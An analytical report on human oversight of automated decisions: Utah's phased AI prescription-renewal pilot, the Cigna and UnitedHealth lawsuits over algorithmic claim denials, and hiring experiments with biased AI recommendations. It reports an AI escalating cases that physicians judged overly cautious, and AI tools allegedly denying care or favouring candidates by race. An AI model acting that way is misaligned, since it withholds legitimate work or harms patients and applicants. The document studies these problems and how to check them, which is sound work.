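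The objection is stronger when an error wrongs a particular person. If the housing agency refuses a valid claim and a tenant loses her home, faster payments to thousands of other people do not make up for it. Treating L as infinite would not help much, because the agency would have to keep adding reviewers as long as each one reduced the chance of error at all. It could instead set a maximum rate for the most serious errors, or have a person examine every refusal, and then use the cost rule for the remaining cases. MASAI also had a fixed limit of this kind, which allowed the researchers to halt the trial if AI-supported screening found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of the usual 5.

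## Utah's plan to remove doctors from prescription renewals in stages

In the Swedish trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram. Utah's plan for repeat prescriptions reduces human review in stages. Physicians at first approve every renewal that an AI system proposes, then check renewals only after they have gone to the pharmacy, and finally check only a small sample.

Doctronic, a New York start-up, makes the system. A Utah resident who is running out of blood pressure tablets can answer a chatbot's questions, pay $4 and get another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. By law, only licensed professionals can normally approve a renewal, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such rules while a company tests a product, which is known as a regulatory sandbox. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that the 12-month contract began in October 2025 and the first renewals followed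 in December.

### What the system may renew

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed despite its title. It lists 192 medicines in nine classes, including contraceptives, five drugs that prevent blood clots, and drugs for diabetes, depression and asthma. The system may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. Doctronic also left out all injectable drugs.

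A patient first proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the label or bottle. The system looks up her prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds records of the medicines pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about her condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and whether she has had the appropriate blood tests. Finally, it either recommends renewal or escalates the case to a physician licensed in Utah.

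The system must escalate a case if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if information conflicts, if the patient may have a complication related to the medicine, or if the case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow. The agreement does not state those thresholds, so an outsider cannot judge how strict they are. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a physician.

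### How many cases each phase requires

The agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | When physicians review | Share of renewals reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | All |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Afterwards | All |
| Three | Everyone after that | Afterwards, every month | 5–10% |

A physician acts as a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, only in phase one. From phase two on, a renewal takes effect before anyone has assessed it, so it would be a solely automated decision under the British regulator's test.

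The signed text sets the number at 250 patients across all the medicines, but Fortune (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each of the nine classes of medicine, or at least 2,250 in all. Utah seems to be applying the stricter rule. In late April, Deseret News (2026) reported that the pilot could not leave phase one until it had refilled at least 250 prescriptions in each class. The office's director can change the plan in writing, but no such amendment appears to be public.

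Fortune also describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases. Under the agreement, physicians review all 1,000 patients' renewals in phase two, and the 10% check comes in phase three. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) also places random sampling in phase three.

The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its public launch in January 2026, and probably still at the end of September. By then the AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals, so at most two of the nine classes could have reached 250. The original contract was due to expire in October unless extended. The state has apparently not announced an extension, although the service still seemed to be open to patients in November.

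Doctronic must report how often physicians agree with the system and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician, but the agreement sets no minimum or maximum for either. The state's letter requires "consistent safety" before phase two but does not define the term.

### The first results

In May 2026 the state published data from the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both describe. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.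 Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious. For every 1,000 cases, that works out as follows:

| 1,000 cases | Number |
|---|---|
| **AI recommends renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agrees | 655 |
| Only the second physician agrees | 43 |
| Neither agrees | 22 |
| **AI escalates** | **280** |
| Physician agrees | 193 |
| Physician considers it overly cautious | 87 |

The state office welcomed excess caution in a new system. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would reduce the 87 unnecessary escalations but might increase the 22 renewals that neither physician accepted. Doctronic would then need to repeat the test.

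In October the radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published figures that Doctronic had reported to the state for January to September. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises them. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter. The rest may include requests from people who gave up or asked for a medicine not on the list, as well as cases that went to physicians. The 72% in the earlier data is therefore probably a share of the cases that reached a recommendation, not of all requests.

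Thirteen of the renewals that physicians reviewed raised safety concerns, and both physicians disagreed with the AI in each case. Nonalgorithmic does not give the number reviewed, so the rate is unclear. It would be 0.6% if physicians reviewed all 2,317 requests, but higher if most requests never reached a recommendation. For example, it would be 2.2% if they reviewed 600.

The 97% figure gives another way to estimate the number of recommended renewals. If the 13 flags are the 3% that neither physician accepted, there were about 430 recommended renewals in total, or between 370 and 520 allowing for rounding. This would fit the other figures, but nobody has confirmed it. Doctronic reports no adverse events, and in phase one a physician could stop an unsafe renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so a flag does not mean that a patient was injured.

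### Why 97% agreement does not mean 97% correct

The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had not approved the renewal. Her review could only raise the score, because she could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but nobody rechecked the 655 approvals, some of which she might have rejected.

Suppose the second physicians, reading all 720 recommended renewals, would also have approved 91%. With 97% approved by at least one physician, both would have approved 91% + 91% − 97%, or 85%. The same opinions would therefore give the AI a score of 97%, 91% or 85%, depending on whether a renewal needs approval from either physician, the first one, or both. Cohen's kappa between the physicians would be only about 0.27, which is too low to make their opinions a firm standard for judging the AI.

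Counting a renewal as approved when either of two physicians approves it can produce a high approval rate even if the reviews are worthless. If each physician approved 80% of renewals at random without reading them, at least one of the two would approve 96%.

The physicians and the AI can also agree on a wrong decision, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a woman takes metformin for diabetes and her kidneys have begun to fail, which can make the drug dangerous. She feels well and has not seen her latest blood test, so she tells the chatbot that nothing has changed. The AI recommends renewal and two careful physicians agree. The case counts as a success, even though all three reached the wrong decision by relying on her answer.

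The physicians who produced these figures are a weak reference standard because they worked for Doctronic, which wants to reach the phase in which it no longer has to pay for a review of every renewal. A buyer would not normally let a vendor's staff decide whether the vendor's product had passed. The physicians also start from a recommendation the AI has already made, which invites automation bias. The state has agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that relied on the AI, if she did not deal directly with the patient. None of this shows that the physicians were careless, and they did question 9% of the recommendations.

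The state has begun its own review with ten volunteer clinicians. Their independence removes the conflict of interest, but if they read only the chatbot's conversations, they too will miss the failing kidneys. Independent physicians would provide a better reference standard if they had the patient's full medical record and decided whether to renew the prescription before seeing the AI's recommendation. Researchers could also follow patients for several months and count hospital admissions related to the medicine.

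### How many cases it takes to rule out a rare harm

Suppose a system completes 250 renewals without seriously harming anyone. If the true rate of serious harm is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still reasonably fits the result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

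p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives an upper limit at 95% confidence:

| Renewals without serious harm | Highest rate that still fits | Harms per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 2,250 | 0.13% | 133 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower than the limit, or even zero, but 250 cases without serious harm are weak evidence of that. If the system seriously harmed one patient in every 1,000, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no serious harm in 250 cases. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year. At a rate of 0.3%, 20,000 renewals would seriously harm 60 people.

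Counting each class of medicine separately makes the evidence considerably better. Among 250 patients across all classes, perhaps eight would be taking one of the five drugs against blood clots. If none of those eight were harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 31%. If no harm occurred in 250 renewals from that class alone, the limit would fall to 1.2%. But if patients used the five drugs equally, each drug would have only 50 renewals.

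The rule also assumes that someone would notice the harm. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding may never tell the company. Ten renewals for one healthy man also provide less evidence than renewals for ten people, and Fierce Healthcare reports that many patients come back for second and third prescriptions.

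In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it takes effect, so an absence of harm shows only that the AI and the physician are safe together. The evidence about the AI alone is the number of renewals that physicians would have stopped. If the estimate of 430 renewals is right, the 13 flags give a rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.8% to 5.1%.

The plan's supporters can reasonably answer that the state has to start somewhere, and that introducing the change in stages limits the damage. In phase two, physicians still read every renewal soon after it goes out, and may catch an error before the patient has taken many tablets. The state can also cancel the agreement at any time. The plan is weakest in phase three, when physicians review only a sample. If they check a random 10% of renewals, on average ten unsafe ones will have gone out by the time the sample includes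 one, and if they check 5%, 20 will have. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected in a letter to the state that human review in such pilots becomes episodic instead of continuous.

The state could choose which renewals to sample according to risk. Under the cost rule from breast screening, a physician's time is worth more on blood thinners than on vitamin D, so she could review every blood thinner renewal and very few for vitamin D.

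Utah could also decide when to move to the next stage by first setting a maximum error rate, then using it to calculate how many cases to review. If the state would accept no more than one seriously unsafe renewal in 1,000, independent physicians with full records would need to review 3,000 renewals in a row without finding one. If they found one, they would need to review about 4,700 in total without finding another.

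Constructed cases can reduce these numbers. Testers could write 300 requests that the system ought to escalate, such as one from a man on a blood thinner who mentions black stools, a sign of bleeding. If the system escalated all 300, it would probably miss no more than 1% of such dangers. If one real request in 100 involves such a danger, at most about one renewal in 10,000 would be unsafe. Establishing that limit with ordinary cases would take 30,000 of them. The result would hold only if the constructed dangers resembled the real ones and patients mentioned their symptoms. The Oxford chatbot trial gives reason to doubt that patients would mention them.

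### The dispute over missing medical records

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it began. They argued that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects and interactions at every refill, and that patients who keep refilling without this may spend months or years on treatment that no longer suits them. In an Associated Press report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, pointed out that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He said he often finds that a patient's medical situation has changed after six months.

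The state refused the next day. It pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. That was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it cannot justify the later phases, in which physicians no longer approve renewals beforehand.

The two sides also disagreed about who should supervise the test. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press that none of the five AI specialists overseeing it was a doctor. The state replied to the board that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it had adopted many of their suggestions. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

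Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues (2026) raise a more specific objection in the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*. Their central point, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, is that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Public documents do not show that Doctronic's system can read a patient's laboratory results or her doctor's notes. In the metformin example, even with perfect escalation rules, the system would still recommend renewal, because nothing the patient told it would trigger them. Lowering the escalation threshold would help only if the system escalated every patient whose kidney results it lacked.

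In a May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that ordinary renewals often involve little information too. In many clinics, a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests. Telehealth companies renew medicines for people whose records they do not have. Utah also lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill, for 30 days or the quantity last supplied, without a prescriber's approval. Requiring Doctronic to have the full record would hold it to a higher standard than these services.

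This is a serious argument, because a patient who cannot use Doctronic may not get a careful doctor instead. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and some of them may stop taking their medicine. It also cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with 125,000 American deaths a year. But Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes only about 30% of this failure to difficulty in getting a prescription. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had no robust evidence after about three months that the pilot was improving matters.

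The office concedes that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may know her history, and an emergency doctor can examine her. The office also acknowledges in its memorandum that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic handles, and that precise national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited, so nobody knows how high the ordinary standard is.

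The office nonetheless recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment. One of its reasons was that the list of medicines already excluded those for which records matter most. That reason is hard to reconcile with the list, which, as Nonalgorithmic points out, includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, both of which require blood tests for safe use.

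The memorandum's proposals also show that a conversation alone is not enough for some of the remaining drugs. Patients taking any of three drugs against blood clots would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, have current laboratory results on file, see a physician at about 90 days and have further reviews twice a year. The memorandum also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July that the list no longer included a drug of that kind. These measures would address much of the *JAMA Internal Medicine* objection for the drugs they cover, but not for metformin.

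An experiment could test the state's comparison directly by randomly assigning consenting patients either to Doctronic, without prior physician review, or to an ordinary clinic's refill queue. Independent physicians with full records would then count the unsafe renewals in each group and the patients who went without medicine they needed. If Doctronic did no worse, the state would have a strong reply to the medical board, even if both groups contained errors. Comparing rare harms would require tens of thousands of patients, far more than the pilot has attracted. Meanwhile, Utah has expanded its use of AI in prescribing. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that in October the state authorised a system to issue first-time acne prescriptions, with a doctor reviewing every case.

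## Doctors' review of automated health insurance denials

Utah's pilot is meant to reduce doctors' checks on an AI system's approvals. When a health insurer refuses to pay for care, American rules generally require a doctor or another qualified professional to take part in the decision. The central question in two lawsuits, one against Cigna and one against UnitedHealth, is whether the insurers' doctors reviewed refusals or merely signed them.

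### Cigna's PxDx system

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test because of persistent bone pain. It confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". The denial letter carried the signature of a medical director, a doctor the insurer employs to judge claims.

ProPublica reported in 2023, from internal records, that a Cigna medical director had rejected about 60,000 claims in one month. Software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checked each test or treatment against a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted as reasons for it. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a medical director, who could reject a whole batch with an electronic signature. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this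 way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

Cigna disputes this account. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of relatively cheap procedures. It also said that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that the software only matches codes, without algorithms or AI. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company says a physician individually reviews the remaining claims, at most 50 at a time. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

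A doctor who signs a decision without opening the file adds nothing to it, whether a short list or a neural network produced it, so it matters little here whether PxDx counts as AI. The 94% figure doesn't address the complaint, which is about the other 6%. A limit of 50 claims per batch doesn't show how long doctors spend on a batch, and one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that 50 claims took ten seconds.

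Former executives said Cigna wanted PxDx because it made refusing claims cheaper. The usual process, in which a nurse screened a claim and a medical director reviewed it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company simply paid many small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Refusing those claims through the usual process would have lost money. Requiring review of refusals can therefore protect patients with small claims, because the insurer may pay those claims to avoid the cost of reviewing them.

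In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the lawsuit against Cigna continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The plaintiffs' plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors operated the system. The judge disagreed that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what Cigna did.

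Cigna won other parts of the ruling. The judge found that PxDx had not processed the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs. He also dismissed every legal claim for wrongly denied benefits, because the plaintiffs had not identified the terms that entitled them to payment. The surviving legal claims concern how Cigna made its decisions, so the plaintiffs could win without proving that any particular denial was medically wrong.

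The case has not reached trial. In a joint stipulation to extend deadlines (2026), filed in August, the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October to represent everyone affected and that Cigna respond in January 2027. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The second dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, which is the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. After a hospital stay, an older patient may need weeks of care in a nursing facility. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long the patient would need it. Potter (2026), a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the tool compares the patient with a database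 of about six million others.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. Potter also cites internal documents showing that in 2023 naviHealth wanted to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length (about five hours for a 20-day stay), and that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

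UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies nearly all the allegations and calls the claim that nH Predict makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise." The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left that question for later. UnitedHealth also argues that federal Medicare law overrides the claims, that the patients did not complete the required appeals, and that they sued the wrong party, according to the *Joint Status Report* (2025).

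As in the Cigna case, the surviving claims rest on the insurer's promise about who would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make them. In the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the patients' lawyers argue that members paid premiums for a review they never received.

The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's purpose, staff incentives and the company's oversight of it, but not its source code or data. The judge cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This timing fits the plaintiffs' account but does not prove that the tool caused the increase or that the additional denials were wrong. The order covers documents from 2017 onwards,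 which should help show what else changed.

By 4 September 2026 the court had not yet allowed the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of other patients, a step called class certification. Their expert reports supporting certification were due on 14 September. No court has yet decided whether either insurer let software replace its doctors.

### Why reversals on appeal do not give the error rate

Many reports say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, but also that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Potter gives figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023 as well. They denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. For every 100,000 denials, taking the second reversal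 rate as exactly 80%, that works out as follows:

| 100,000 denials | nH Predict, as alleged | All Medicare Advantage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 180 | 9,600 |
| Appealed and upheld | 20 | 2,400 |
| Never appealed | 99,800 | 88,000 |
| Fewest that could be wrong | 180 | 9,600 |
| Most that could be wrong | 99,980 | 97,600 |

The last two rows assume that every appeal reached the right answer. The full error rate is

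share wrong = (share appealed × reversal rate) + (share not appealed × error rate among those)

Nobody has measured the error rate among denials that patients did not appeal. If only 0.2% of patients appeal, that rate almost entirely determines the overall error rate, so the alleged figures are as consistent with an overall error rate of 1% as with one of 90%.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate too high as an estimate for all denials. But a frail patient with an equally strong case may be too ill to appeal, and someone facing a small bill may just pay it, so a low appeal rate is poor evidence that patients accept the decisions. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

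Appeal outcomes are also an imperfect reference standard. An insurer may reverse a denial because the patient's doctor has sent a missing document, so the original decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available. An appeal can also uphold a mistake. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor rejected the claim because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside doctor reversed the decision seven months after the test.

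An insurer or regulator could estimate the error rate by having independent doctors judge a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed. If they found 80 wrong denials in a sample of 400, the estimated error rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16% to 24%. This sample would give a much better estimate than thousands of appeals, because appealed denials are not a random sample of all denials.

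### What the law requires

California already allowed only a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional to deny or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, extends this principle to software by barring AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on those grounds. A qualified professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The tool also may not base its output solely on data about other patients.

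Other states have followed with different wording. Nebraska bars insurers from using an AI algorithm as the sole basis for a denial, a rule an insurer could claim to satisfy by adding a signature. Texas bars companies that review claims from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Arizona comes closest to requiring a real review, because a medical director must personally review each medical-necessity denial and use independent medical judgement.

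State insurance laws generally do not cover Medicare Advantage or employers who pay their workers' medical claims themselves. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage require a physician or another professional with suitable expertise to review a denial based on medical necessity. In 2024 guidance, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, said that insurers may use software to predict how long a patient will need care but may not end the care based on that prediction alone. If the plaintiffs' account of nH Predict is accurate, the practice they describe would break this rule today.

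CMS divided the work the same way in its own pilot, WISeR, planned for six states from January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and nerve stimulators, under traditional Medicare. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request does not qualify. However, the companies earn a share of the spending their reviews avoid, so the clinicians work for businesses that gain financially from denials.

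Federal law may change. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) covers AI legislation before Congress, and a House bill, H.R. 10210, also concerns this area.

### When a wrong approval is also dangerous

These rules commonly let software approve a request but require a qualified person to decide to refuse it. One reason is that a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment or with a bill she cannot pay, while a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money. The insurer also has more financial reason to look for wrong approvals than for wrong denials. The rule saves work too, because most requests are straightforward.

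The pattern depends on a doctor having already examined the patient and ordered the treatment, so the insurer's approval adds no new medical decision. In Utah's pilot, by contrast, the AI's approval is the medical decision, and a wrong one could send a patient a dangerous drug. Software that clears a woman after breast screening also gives her a favourable answer, but a missed cancer is the error she most needs someone to catch.

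An insurer may be the only party who can see that two doctors have prescribed drugs that interact, or that a surgeon keeps ordering needless operations. If it approves these requests automatically, it loses a chance to prevent harm. Muney defended PxDx partly by saying that Cigna had designed it to prevent payment for unneeded or even harmful care. But PxDx reviewed claims after treatment, so a denial came too late to protect the patient, although it might discourage doctors from ordering the same treatment again.

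Wrong approvals can also cost employers money, because many large American employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them. Emerson (2026) reports in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* that six employers have sued UnitedHealth over claims it allegedly should not have approved. If the employers are right, they paid for errors that patients had no reason to appeal.

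Some approvals are partial refusals. If a doctor requests 30 days of nursing care and software approves 16, the insurer has refused 14 days. Software should be allowed to approve a request on its own only when it approves the whole request. For full approvals, the insurer could have a person review high-risk categories, such as major surgery and combinations of strong painkillers, and a random sample of the rest.

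### How to measure whether a review is real

A requirement that a doctor decide every refusal can still produce 1.2-second reviews. Meaningful review requires competence, information, time, authority and freedom from pressure to agree with the software. An insurer can measure each of these:

| Condition | Measure |
|---|---|
| Competence | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch, in each field of medicine |
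| Case information | Share of decisions for which the reviewer opened the relevant records |
| Time | Minutes per case, including the share decided in under a minute |
| Authority | Share of the software's proposals that reviewers override, compared with its known error rate |
| No pressure to agree | Override and catch rates before and after a change in targets, pay or discipline |

The average time per case can be long even when most reviews are very short. If a reviewer spends 100 minutes on one case and one minute on each of nine others, her average is 10.9 minutes. A proper review needs enough time, but the time recorded doesn't prove that one took place, because she can leave a file open while doing something else.

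The override rate is more useful once the insurer knows the software's error rate from a random audit. Suppose the software proposes 10,000 denials and 20% are wrong. Reviewers who caught every error and made none of their own would override 2,000. If the actual reviewers override only 200, they have let at least 1,800 wrong denials through. They may lack the authority to disagree or trust the software too much.

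An override rate of 20% would not prove that the reviewers are good, because they might override the wrong cases. If 500 of their 2,000 overrides corrected a wrong denial, they would have overturned 1,500 sound denials and missed the other 1,500 wrong ones. Perfect reviewers would also override 20%, so the insurer could not tell these reviewers from perfect ones by override rate alone.

An insurer can measure how often reviewers catch incorrect denials by adding invented cases to their ordinary queue. In these cases, the software proposes a denial but the file contains clear evidence for approval, such as a note that the patient cannot climb the stairs to her home. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 50% to 69%. The insurer should also include invented cases where denial is correct, because otherwise a reviewer who overturned everything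 would get a perfect score. A handful of cases per reviewer is too few to rank individuals, but the combined results can show whether the process works as a whole.

Performance measures can put pressure on reviewers. ProPublica reported that Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. A target for overrides would also be harmful, because reviewers would overturn sound decisions to meet it. The reported naviHealth target is worse, because it would directly penalise staff for departing from the prediction. A reviewer's pay should not depend on how often she refuses requests or agrees with the software.

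Real review takes a lot of staff time. At ten minutes each, 100,000 cases take a million minutes, or 16,667 hours. A reviewer who works 220 days a year and spends six hours a day on cases has 1,320 hours available. The table also shows what happens if software approves 94% of cases, as Cigna says PxDx does:

| 100,000 cases a year | Hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, ten minutes each | 16,667 | 12.6 |
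| Only the 6,000 not approved by software, ten minutes each | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Those 6,000 plus a random 1% of approvals | 1,157 | 0.9 |
| All cases, 1.2 seconds each | 33 | 0.03 |

An insurer would need 13 reviewers to examine every case, but only one to examine every proposed refusal and a sample of approvals. Complicated cases take longer than ten minutes, and the reviewer would need colleagues in other specialties and someone to cover absences. An insurer would also need more staff if its software approved fewer cases.

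Muney told ProPublica that manual review would be inefficient and would mean hiring many more medical directors. At 300,000 refusals in two months, Cigna would have needed about 227 full-time reviewers to spend ten minutes on each. But if a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $25. Cigna expected to save about $135 on each refused nerve test, so it would still have saved about $110 after paying for the review.

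## Hiring experiments on whether reviewers correct a biased AI

The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth allege that doctors decided cases without examining them. Hiring experiments have tested reviewers who assess the applicants themselves. Many employers rely on such reviewers. In a survey cited by the University of Washington (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

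Bias in AI hiring tools is a practical problem. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that more than one in four applications from Black job seekers were for positions where the algorithm's results were unequal enough to trigger federal discrimination scrutiny. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. In May 2025, a federal judge in California provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over, without deciding whether the software discriminates.

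### Choosing candidates with a biased AI

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). These four were about equally qualified, and their names and memberships signalled their race. The fifth candidate lacked the qualifications, so attentive participants had to choose two men from one group and one from the other, which showed which group they favoured.

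Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then with three sets of simulated recommendations in random order. One set was neutral, recommending one white and one non-white candidate. Another was severely biased, recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The third was moderately biased, favouring either white or non-white candidates by as much as three real language models had favoured white candidates.

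The table gives the share of choices that favoured white candidates. The figures for people are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
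| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Non-white candidates only | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the AI's bias was moderate, people's choices did not differ significantly from the AI's, and they resisted severe bias only slightly. Even among participants who called the recommendations poor, the chance of favouring white candidates for high-status jobs fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white ones. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

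Following the AI was reasonable in any single case, since the four candidates were equally good and the participant had to break the tie. The harm appears only over many decisions, and each participant saw just one moderately biased and one severely biased set. The AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a reviewer who sees a few files will pass on a bias, but it cannot show whether the reviewer would choose a worse candidate on an AI's recommendation.

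Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious associations between race and status. They were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs than participants who had not taken it first, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The evidence is therefore weaker than the university's report of a 13% reduction in bias suggests. Wilson and colleagues also report no sign that the test made people follow the AI less. When the AI's recommendations were neutral, people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates, as they had without AI.

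### Professional reviewers

Professionals with money at stake did not do much better. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people as an employee or borrower, and earned more if the person they chose performed well.

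One group of professionals decided alone. Another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic. This group still followed the generic AI as often as the second group followed the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because the professionals overrode it to suit their own preferences. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians preferred Italians.

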